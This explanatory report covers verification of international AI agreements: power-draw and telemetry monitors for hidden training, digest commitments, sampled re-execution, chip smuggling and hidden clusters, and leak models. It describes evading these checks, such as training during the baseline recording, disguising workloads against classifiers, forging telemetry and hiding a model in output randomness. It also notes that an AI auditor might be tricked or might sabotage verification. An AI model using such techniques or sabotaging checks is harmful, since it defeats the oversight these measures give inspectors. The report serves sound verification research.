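Very fine measurements of a chip's power supply can reveal what it is computing, though an ordinary meter cannot. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. He fitted a statistical model to the current drawn by the declared work alone, so that it would flag any other work, including kinds he had not foreseen. The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of an AI model, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if it held, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any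 of them.

The monitor's weak point was the baseline recording of declared work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making that recording, the monitor later missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. The opposite error was easy to notice, because the alarm was on almost constantly when a type of declared work was missing from the baseline altogether. Inspectors who use such a monitor therefore have to supervise the baseline session at least as closely as anything afterwards.

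Records can also come from the chips themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Virginia, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply every second, such as temperature, power and memory use. A classifier built from 1,404 runs on nine chip models told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, an evader then devised disguises and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. In the hardest cases, where the disguise was new to the classifier and its designer had studied how the classifier worked, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised work that spanned several chips, which is encouraging because large training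 runs use thousands.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) observed that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, but their results hold only if the readings are genuine, and an operator that controls the software could falsify them, as it could other records. They conclude that the scheme needs a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, a signed channel to the inspectors and protected monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such methods need tamper-resistant reading paths and attested firmware, which do not exist yet.

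### Digests lodged in advance

A digest, or hash, is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A developer can therefore give inspectors a digest without revealing the file, and inspectors who later obtain the file can confirm that it has not changed. If each entry in a log also includes the digest of the entry before it, anyone who alters March's entry must also alter every later entry to keep the digests consistent.

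For the biology test, the developer would submit digests of the plan, the grading code and the model before the test, and a digest of the raw outputs straight afterwards. It could still submit a digest of false outputs, because a digest doesn't show whether the data is genuine. But it would have to finish the forgery that afternoon, before it knew what inspectors would ask or what other evidence they would find, and it couldn't revise the forgery later. The digest of the model also makes it harder to pass off a weaker model, because inspectors can ask for the file that matches the digest, run it in a secure facility and check whether it performs like the product on sale.

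*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the idea to training. Each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's design, protected firmware on the chip would pause at random moments and store a digest of those weights. Before training began, the developer would lodge digests of the data and settings. It would also keep a transcript of the run, containing the data in order, the settings and periodic copies of the whole model. An inspector who later took a digest from a chip could demand the transcript of the run that produced it.

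The developer commits itself before it knows which weights the chip will capture, so it cannot work backwards from them to an innocent-looking transcript. Shavit thought that faking a transcript would probably be very hard but did not prove it, and he left a secure protocol as an open problem. He also noted that the commitment is difficult to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes. Inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, so that a forger has to satisfy checks it has never seen.

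The most ambitious design covers everything that enters or leaves a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every outside link to compute digests of the traffic and send only those to the inspectors. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other receives, so neither has to trust the other's equipment. The operator stores the full traffic. If inspectors challenge a digest, the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared work generated it.

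The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They also calculate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could still smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days by hiding it in the small random variations of a model's ordinary answers. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, because inspectors could then spot any deviation.

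### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can catch an invented record by doing the work again. Repeating all 10,000 answers in the biology test takes only about four chip-hours, but repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Shavit therefore proposed, following earlier research on proving ownership of models, that inspectors repeat only sampled segments. They would start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the declared data and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. They cannot expect an exact match, because small hardware variations make two runs of the same training drift apart.

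*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test that takes less computation. It relies on the finding that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. An inspector can take a saved copy of the model and measure how well it does on a sample of the text declared for that segment, to check whether the model had just trained on it. Sampling 1% of the data kept the new tests to about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. In experiments, mainly on a model with 124 million parameters (weights), the method exposed faked intermediate copies, transcripts spliced together from two runs, and data that the developer had declared but not trained on.

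The method has trouble detecting undeclared additions, because inspectors can't test a model on text they don't know about. Repeating the affected training segment does reveal the extra data, but inspectors have to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues conceded that a modest addition confined to a few segments would escape detection. This is a serious gap for an agreement, because a cheat would often want to train on forbidden data as well as the declared data.

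In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) confirmed the gap and closed much of it. Their software writes a signed record of every training step, with digests of the data and of the model's state before and after, and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough to affect the model meaningfully. In their large-scale tests, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The software works, though on models far smaller than the leading ones.

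Liu and Sharma built their scheme so that researchers could trust each other's published results. It depends on a protected program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate that program. That assumption may be reasonable for a university group with a paper to publish, but an intelligence service would target the program first.

### How many checks are enough

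Let *f* be the share of records that are false, *n* the number that inspectors pick at random, and *s* the chance that a check exposes a false record when it lands on one. The probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of records are false and inspectors check 300, they have a 95% chance of finding a false one, provided a check always exposes a false record (*s* = 1). If a check exposes a false record only one time in five (*s* = 0.2), the chance drops to 45%, and inspectors need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a very large archive needs no more checks than a modest one. Cankaya and colleagues use the formula with *s* = 1 and calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

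Interlocking records help because they force a cheat to falsify more of them. The developer that wanted to turn 38% into 12% had to replace 2,600 of 10,000 outputs, which makes *f* 26%. Rerunning ten randomly chosen outputs on the right model would then expose the fraud with a probability of 95%. But if a fraud needs only one false entry among 10,000, checking 300 entries at random would find it only 3% of the time, so inspectors should always examine the few decisive records, such as the start of a large training run.

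Shavit's plan for inspecting chips has the same structure. Here *f* is the share of a developer's chips that took part in the forbidden run, and *s* is the chance that such a chip stored a digest in the relevant month. With one digest every ten days on average, *s* is 95%. To have a 90% chance of catching a run that occupied about 4,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips during that year. To look for smaller runs worldwide, among 10 million chips, Shavit estimated that it would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

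The formula overstates the inspectors' chance of detection because it treats each check as a fresh chance to notice the forgery. Suppose instead that *s* is 0.2 because there is a one-in-five chance that the inspectors' method can recognise this kind of forgery at all. If it can't, all 300 checks will miss it. The probability of detection is then about 19%, and more checks cannot raise it above 20%. Under that assumption, adding a second method that works differently would help more than repeating the first another thousand times.

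If forbidden work never enters the records, *f* is zero and sampling the records cannot find it. Unreported computing appeals to cheaters for this reason, since it leaves the declared records true.

### Signatures and records on request

Most of these technical checks are still designs or laboratory results. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states could probably get around checks built into chips or attached to them until research had advanced considerably. Several of these ideas moved from design to laboratory testing in 2026, but not to testing in a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

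Two cheaper options need no new technology. One is to have several employees, say five from different divisions, periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Scher judges such attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. American chief executives must similarly certify their company's accounts, and that rule has force because they can be prosecuted for signing a false certificate. When a government orders the fraud, its own prosecutors are no threat to the signers, so the value of the statements depends on whether those insiders keep silent.

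The other option is to require developers to keep records of meetings, code changes and chip use, and to hand over whatever inspectors ask for. Scher thinks this would be easier than placing auditors permanently inside a company, and probably more acceptable, but would give weaker evidence. One likely reason is that a resident auditor can watch the work happen, whereas a developer answering a request has time to prepare. Submitting digests in advance would remove much of that time. Scher mentions a related idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code that auditors could examine later.

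### Forgery and auditing with AI

Language models make some of this forgery easy. They can write a plausible test plan, a reviewer's comments and thousands of wrong but credible answers to biology questions, and they can keep names, dates and totals consistent across all of them. They also reduce the number of people who have to know about the forgery.

Records anchored to file digests or physical measurements are harder to falsify. Being able to write fluent logs doesn't help an AI system find a second file with a given digest, and the system cannot change how much electricity a past training run used. It can, however, help a cheat look for ways to arrange real work so that the measurements look innocent.

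Automation could help auditors too, because an automated auditor could read every entry instead of a sample and compare each with all the others, which people rarely have time to do. Scher thinks automated methods, such as AI review of code, would be the best way to monitor declared organisations, partly because they could report violations without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. But inspectors would need assurance that the review happened every time and covered the right code. They would also need to know that the reviewing system was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it was not sabotaging the verification.

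In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes another drawback. In the US–China agreement he imagines, AI developers and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat compares them with inventories of chips. AI would make that comparison more powerful, but it would also let the secretariat's members infer more from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Governments that feared this would hand over less, so inspectors could end up with worse records.

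There is little evidence on which side gains more. None of the 2026 studies set an AI forger against an AI auditor over a full set of test records. The closest test is Rahman and Tajdari's, which set disguised training against their classifier. New disguises often worked at first but failed once the classifier had examples of them. If that pattern carries over to documents, much depends on whether inspectors can recheck old records with new methods. A later auditor could then catch a cheat that this year's auditor missed, provided that the records still exist and nobody can alter them. Kimpson's monitor has had a weaker test, since he did not try it against an operator that adjusted its disguise in response to the detector.

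### Iraq's growth medium

Iraq in the 1990s is an example of a state that controlled its own paperwork but not all the evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. Iraq admitted only to a small defensive research programme.

By early 1995 UNSCOM had learned from foreign governments and suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria, in the late 1980s. Hospitals use growth medium to diagnose infections, and Iraq said it had bought the medium for that purpose. But Iraqi hospitals used no more than about 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, but the medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, although hospital laboratories normally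 buy small packs because the medium deteriorates after opening. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had gone to regional hospitals and been destroyed by rioters after the war.

UNSCOM reported the discrepancy to the Security Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it denied putting either into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents on these programmes, and it blamed Kamel for hiding them.

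UNSCOM later reported that Iraq had used forged documents, among other methods, to conceal its activities. Iraq could forge papers about what happened to the growth medium inside the country, but it could not alter the sales records of companies abroad. In an AI agreement, chip manufacturers' sales records could provide the same check. Comparing Iraq's papers with the sales records was slow, however, and inspectors had been in the country for four years by then. The comparison could also show only that medium was missing, and Iraq admitted to the filled weapons after a senior insider had left.

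Poor records later hurt Iraq as well. It said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had kept too few records for inspectors to confirm the quantities. Suspicion that it still had some lasted until the 2003 invasion, after which American-led investigators found no stockpiles.

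## Running a second, hidden pipeline

A developer that does forbidden work only on undeclared chips doesn't have to forge logs. But it has to build a second development effort complete enough to produce a model, while keeping the declared project running as cover.

### What the front can supply

A hidden pipeline needs chips, electricity, a building with cooling, training data, software and people who know how to use them. The declared project can supply some of these, mainly the ones that can be taken without leaving a gap. Copying data or software leaves the original in place, but a chip moved to another building is missing from the first one.

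| Requirement | Can it come from the declared project? |
|---|---|
| Chips | Not if inspectors count them |
| Power, cooling and buildings | Only at a site that inspectors visit |
| Training data | Yes, by copying |
| Code and methods | Yes, by copying or from memory |
| Trained models | Yes, by copying |
| Researchers | Partly, though colleagues and inspectors may notice their absence |

A cheat can copy the digital inputs with almost no effort unless inspectors can monitor everything that leaves the declared data centre. It may not even have to train a model from scratch, since it can continue training a copy of the declared project's latest model.

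Openness makes such copying easier. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of the declared projects' total progress under those terms. The estimate falls to 24% if only selected auditors, working in isolation, can see the research, and to 7% under the tightest security, which lets the auditors tell the outside world almost nothing. These figures are guesses, but they suggest a drawback that the deterrence argument tends to leave out. Exposing a developer's methods to outsiders makes forgery harder, but it also makes a hidden pipeline easier to run. The plan would therefore let declared projects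 advance mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can guard, and hold back the invention of new methods, which can spread to covert projects.

Nobody can copy the physical inputs that a hidden pipeline needs. According to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 100,000 H100 chips need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The chips also need constant attention. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians have to be close by because many repairs are manual, such as reseating a cable. Largely for this reason, Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide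 a large cluster on land than under the sea.

### Two efforts instead of one

Dividing chips between a front pipeline and a hidden one slows both. A training run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes at least ten months on 1,000 of the same chips. The hidden team can also run fewer experiments at once, so it waits longer to find out which ideas work.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a companion post from the AI Futures Project, puts a rough number on this. Its subject is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make this process six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, the speed of research is proportional to

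(research computing)^0.78.

A developer that hid a tenth of its research computing would then run the hidden pipeline at about 17% of its original speed and the front at 92%. If it hid half, each would run at about 58%. The two speeds add up to more than 100%, but much of the extra is duplicated work, because the two teams would be solving many of the same problems. The hidden team can use whatever the front discovers, but the front can't use a hidden discovery without explaining where the idea came from.

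There is no comparable estimate for splitting a team of people, though the loss is probably similar. A hidden team can't recruit openly or ask most of its former colleagues for help, and any of its members could reveal the project. The developer's best researchers would help the hidden pipeline most, but inspectors are also most likely to ask about them. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI development, a small enough group for intelligence agencies to notice if many of them vanish from public view.

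AI systems may remove much of this difficulty. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workforces could make large engineering projects much easier to keep secret. Scher likewise points out that most AI research now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI systems could do the experts' work. The hidden pipeline would then need fewer people but more chips, because the AI systems replacing those people would also run on chips.

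### How many chips could go missing

Smuggling is the best evidence that chips can disappear. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

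Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, for a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI discounted the allegations for error, then scaled them up on the assumption that only about a quarter of the smuggling had become public, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

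The other method used the number of dealers in China selling banned chips and the volume each one handled, and gave a median of 700,000. The two results are close, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The assumed detection rate is also a guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated a lower figure of 452,000 over the same period, which is still well within Epoch AI's range.

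Smuggling has continued since. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips that reached China through university purchases and through shipments via Southeast Asia. In November, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported that racks of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips had turned up in a Chinese data centre. The same month, researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026). Researchers can find such signs only if a developer releases its model, and a secret project does not need to release one.

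Nvidia is introducing a tool that checks where its chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the tool's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

The smuggling figures may overstate or understate what a state could hide under an agreement. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and selling them is legal in China, so nobody there had to conceal them from the authorities or gather them into one secret project. But most known smugglers were private dealers working for profit, and a government that planned a diversion in advance might do better.

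*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses chip supply to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Most of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has listed.

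The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion beneath the companion post, assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal and that the United States competently carries out the plan's safeguards. Under these assumptions, it forecasts that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

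The plan's co-author puts the median at roughly 0.5% of world computing. The group's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million would be 0.75% of that. The two percentages would agree if the total had reached 300 million by the time the deal began. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

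| What the figure counts | Source | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 | about 3% |
| Chips that investigators could not trace to an owner | Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million (chips of all types) | about 5% |
| Chips China could divert before a deal in 2029, median | *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* | 1.5 million | 0.5% to 0.75% |
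| Covert project in one branch of the 2029 scenario | The same group | 500,000 | 0.25% |

Covert projects of the last two sizes would have more chips than the figures suggest but pose less of a threat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a project with 0.5% would have at most a twentieth of OpenAI's share. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million chips go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the smaller covert project has. By the formula above, that project would move about 60 times more slowly than an unrestricted effort with all those chips. But the deal deliberately slows the declared projects, so even a slow covert project can gain on them. The co-author puts the risk that one overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond,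 at about 20%.

### Finding the buildings

A hidden cluster also needs a physical site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings that small have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

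The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier on satellite images. The classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The limit also doesn't account for owners who try to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, if owners did, nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site at the upper end difficult to hide.

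A cheat with 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need at least five sites of the largest size that might escape notice, or 50 of the smallest. Each additional site needs builders, a power supply and technicians. If each site independently had a 10% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of discovering at least one would be 41% with five sites and over 99% with 50. But larger sites are easier to find, so the gap would be narrower.

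The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined the extreme case, in which a cheater trains one model across thousands of small clusters connected over the internet. MIRI's proposed agreement originally required parties to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The older A100 chip can have as much memory as an H100 but has only about a third of the computing capacity, so a cluster of about 50 A100s could go unregistered under the original rule. Under the new one, any cluster of more than 16 such A100s must be registered.

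In MIRI's simulations, this change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and required five times as many clusters. The network would need tens of thousands of clusters, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep that secret. The exact multiples are uncertain because the simulator extrapolates from small published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. The added cost comes from a few words about hardware registration, however, and would be the same if the agreement required no safety tests.

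### What the procedures add

Most of the difficulties described so far come from needing hidden hardware. Chip tracking makes the hardware hard to collect, and the search for undeclared sites makes it hard to run. Requiring safety tests adds almost no difficulty, because a cheater can perform them at the declared project, which serves as cover.

Procedures still help, because a cheat builds a hidden pipeline only if it can't use its declared chips. If inspectors know where every chip is but don't check what it is computing, the cheat can train the forbidden model in its declared data centre. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99% of the computing that matters for AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, so this would be by far the easiest way to cheat.

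A small example shows how the two kinds of check work together. On the scale used earlier, suppose that training the forbidden model on declared chips carries a burden (concealment cost plus expected penalty) of 0.1 if nobody checks their use and 1.0 if inspectors do. A hidden pipeline carries a burden of 0.3 if chips are easy to collect and 0.9 if the parties track chips and search for sites. The cheat picks whichever route is cheaper:

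| | Nobody checks use of declared chips | Inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking or site search | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tracking and site search | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With these invented numbers, tracking chips alone adds nothing, checking their use alone adds 0.2, and doing both adds 0.8. The pattern holds whenever the cheater can choose freely between the two routes. The value of accounting for chip use so depends heavily on how well the parties track chips, and a negotiator who has secured only one of the two should be cautious about claiming much deterrence for it.

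Parties could also close the declared route by switching the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean doing this and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking declared work are not ready. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that the chips were idle, and no safety procedure would be involved. The parties would need checks on use if they wanted to keep their data centres running for permitted work, as they almost certainly would.

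### Small experiments and large runs

Accounting for chip hours may not be enough, because a cheat can use declared chips for a run of permitted size that depends on forbidden research. For example, it might discover a better training method on a few secret chips and then want to apply it on a large scale. The large clusters are declared, so Scher proposes that inspectors require developers to submit the code for their training runs and check that each method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A cheat could still discover a method in secret, but it would need enough secret chips to exploit it.

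Scher designed this for an agreement that halts frontier research, where any unfamiliar method is suspicious. In an agreement that permits research, such as one that only requires tests before large runs, honest developers would submit new methods every week. The review would then either produce constant false alarms or let most new methods through.

The discovery itself is very hard to prevent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into developing each one. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Eight H100s fit into a single server and are half of MIRI's registration threshold, so a cheat could own them under that agreement without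 declaring them. Scher regards clusters of this size as effectively undetectable.

This is a strong objection to any claim that inspectors could stop secret research, but a weaker one to the claim that they could stop its use. The other half of Barnett's innovations needed more hardware, and among those that used significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. His count also gives minor refinements and major advances equal weight. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and research which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. A team with eight chips may therefore collect promising methods without knowing which would work in a large model. To find out, the team needs a large cluster, and the review keeps it from using the declared ones.

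The faster methods improve, the sooner this obstacle disappears. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two thirds every year, a model that takes 500,000 chips today would take about 18,500 after three years, close to the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first for this reason, while chip tracking and the monitoring of declared sites hold up better. The parties could delay the failure by restricting research, but much of that research needs only a server, so the restrictions would be hard to enforce.

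### Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is the best-known case of a second site built alongside a declared programme. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had tracked the uranium at Iran's declared plant, Natanz, since 2003.

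On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years, and that Iran had written the letter because it had learned that the site had been discovered. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with some 50,000 planned at Natanz. That was far too few to fuel a power station, but American officials thought the plant was the right size to make enough uranium for a bomb or two a year. Iran said it was a peaceful backup in case someone attacked Natanz.

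Inspectors first entered in October 2009 and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed. Inspections at Natanz had played little visible part in exposing the site, since the records kept there did not have to cover it. They had probably helped earlier, by creating a high risk of discovery if Iran made bomb material at Natanz, where inspectors weighed the uranium and reviewed camera footage. If Iran wanted the option of making it in secret, it needed another plant, and digging one into a mountain gave foreign agencies years in which to notice.

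The inspections also made a secret plant harder to supply. Centrifuges run on uranium hexafluoride, a gas that Iran produced at a declared factory in Isfahan, and inspectors tracked the uranium there too. To run Fordow in secret, Iran would have had to divert gas without the inspectors noticing or build a second secret plant to make more.

Once Fordow was a declared site, inspections there could reveal violations directly. In January 2023 inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations.

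A hidden AI pipeline would depend less on the declared one than Fordow did on Iran's declared sites. A centrifuge plant needs a steady supply of uranium, whereas a cluster of chips can run for years on a single copy of the data and code. The closest equivalent of the factory in Isfahan is the chip industry, where a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and three companies make the specialised memory. Accounting for uranium at declared sites limited what Iran could do at a secret one. In an AI agreement, inspectors at chip factories would do most of that job, and they would have to start before a cheater had stockpiled the chips it needed.

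## Trusting more people to keep quiet

A party that cheats by forging records or running a hidden pipeline has to trust everyone who helps, and any of them might tell an inspector, a journalist or a foreign government. Procedures make such a leak more likely in two ways.

Verification procedures increase the number of people who must know about any cheating. In the biology test described earlier, a developer wanted to report a score of 12% instead of 38%. The staff who ran the test know the real score. The employee who reviewed the outputs probably does too, and so does whoever altered the files. If the agreement had not required the test, none of them would have had anything to hide. A hidden pipeline involves fewer such people, because the testers at the declared project can do honest work without knowing that another project exists. The procedures that add witnesses to a hidden pipeline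 are those that cover the whole organisation, such as staff logs, chip inventories and signed statements that no forbidden research is under way.

Procedures also give engineers something more definite to report than a worry that their employer is moving too fast, which colleagues may reasonably disagree with. An engineer who has seen a 38% test score falsely logged as 12% can name the test, the date and the person who signed the entry, and can perhaps copy the file, without having to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous.

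Relying on insiders to report cheating may work less well when the procedure is unproven. An employee who thinks a test is worthless may regard a false score as padded paperwork that isn't worth risking a career to report. Forging a file takes the same work whether or not the procedure makes AI safer, but an insider's willingness to speak may well depend on whether it does. The procedure's value matters less when the false record hides forbidden development, since the employee can object to the development itself.

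### A simple leak model

Let *N* be the number of people who know a secret, *t* the number of years they have to keep it, and *q* the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If they all act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N*·*t*).

With an invented *q* of 0.05%, a secret that 200 people share has a 26% chance of coming out within three years. If a new procedure forces 50 more people to handle false records, the chance rises to 31%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance is 3%, and adding the same 50 people would raise it to 10%. The procedure therefore increases the chance of exposure slightly more for a small conspiracy than for a large one.

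Making the falsehood more definite could raise the chance of exposure more than adding people would. If it doubled *q* for all 250 people, the chance would rise from 31% to 53%, though nobody has measured whether it has that effect.

The best-known attempt to estimate *q* is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, in which the physicist Grimes (2016) set out to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He used three American secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards from the number of people and years. PRISM, with 30,000 people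 over six years, gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gave nearly the same. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as much.

The invented figure of 0.05% is therefore twice Grimes's highest estimate and about 120 times his lowest. The choice makes an enormous difference to the chance of exposure within three years:

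| People who know | *q* = 0.05% (invented) | *q* = 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | *q* = 0.00041% (Grimes's lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 70 | 10% | 5% | 0.09% |
| 200 | 26% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 250 | 31% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 1,254 | 85% | 60% | 1.5% |

The last row is the number of contributors Google DeepMind listed for its first Gemini models, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. At Grimes's lowest rate, 50 more record-handlers add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a leak, and no realistic procedure would add enough witnesses to deter a cheat.

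### Problems with the estimates

Soon after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's formula failed for groups that change in size. Some of the graphs showed the chance that a secret had come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes replaced the formula in *Correction* (2016). The three rates stand because he had calculated them for groups of constant size.

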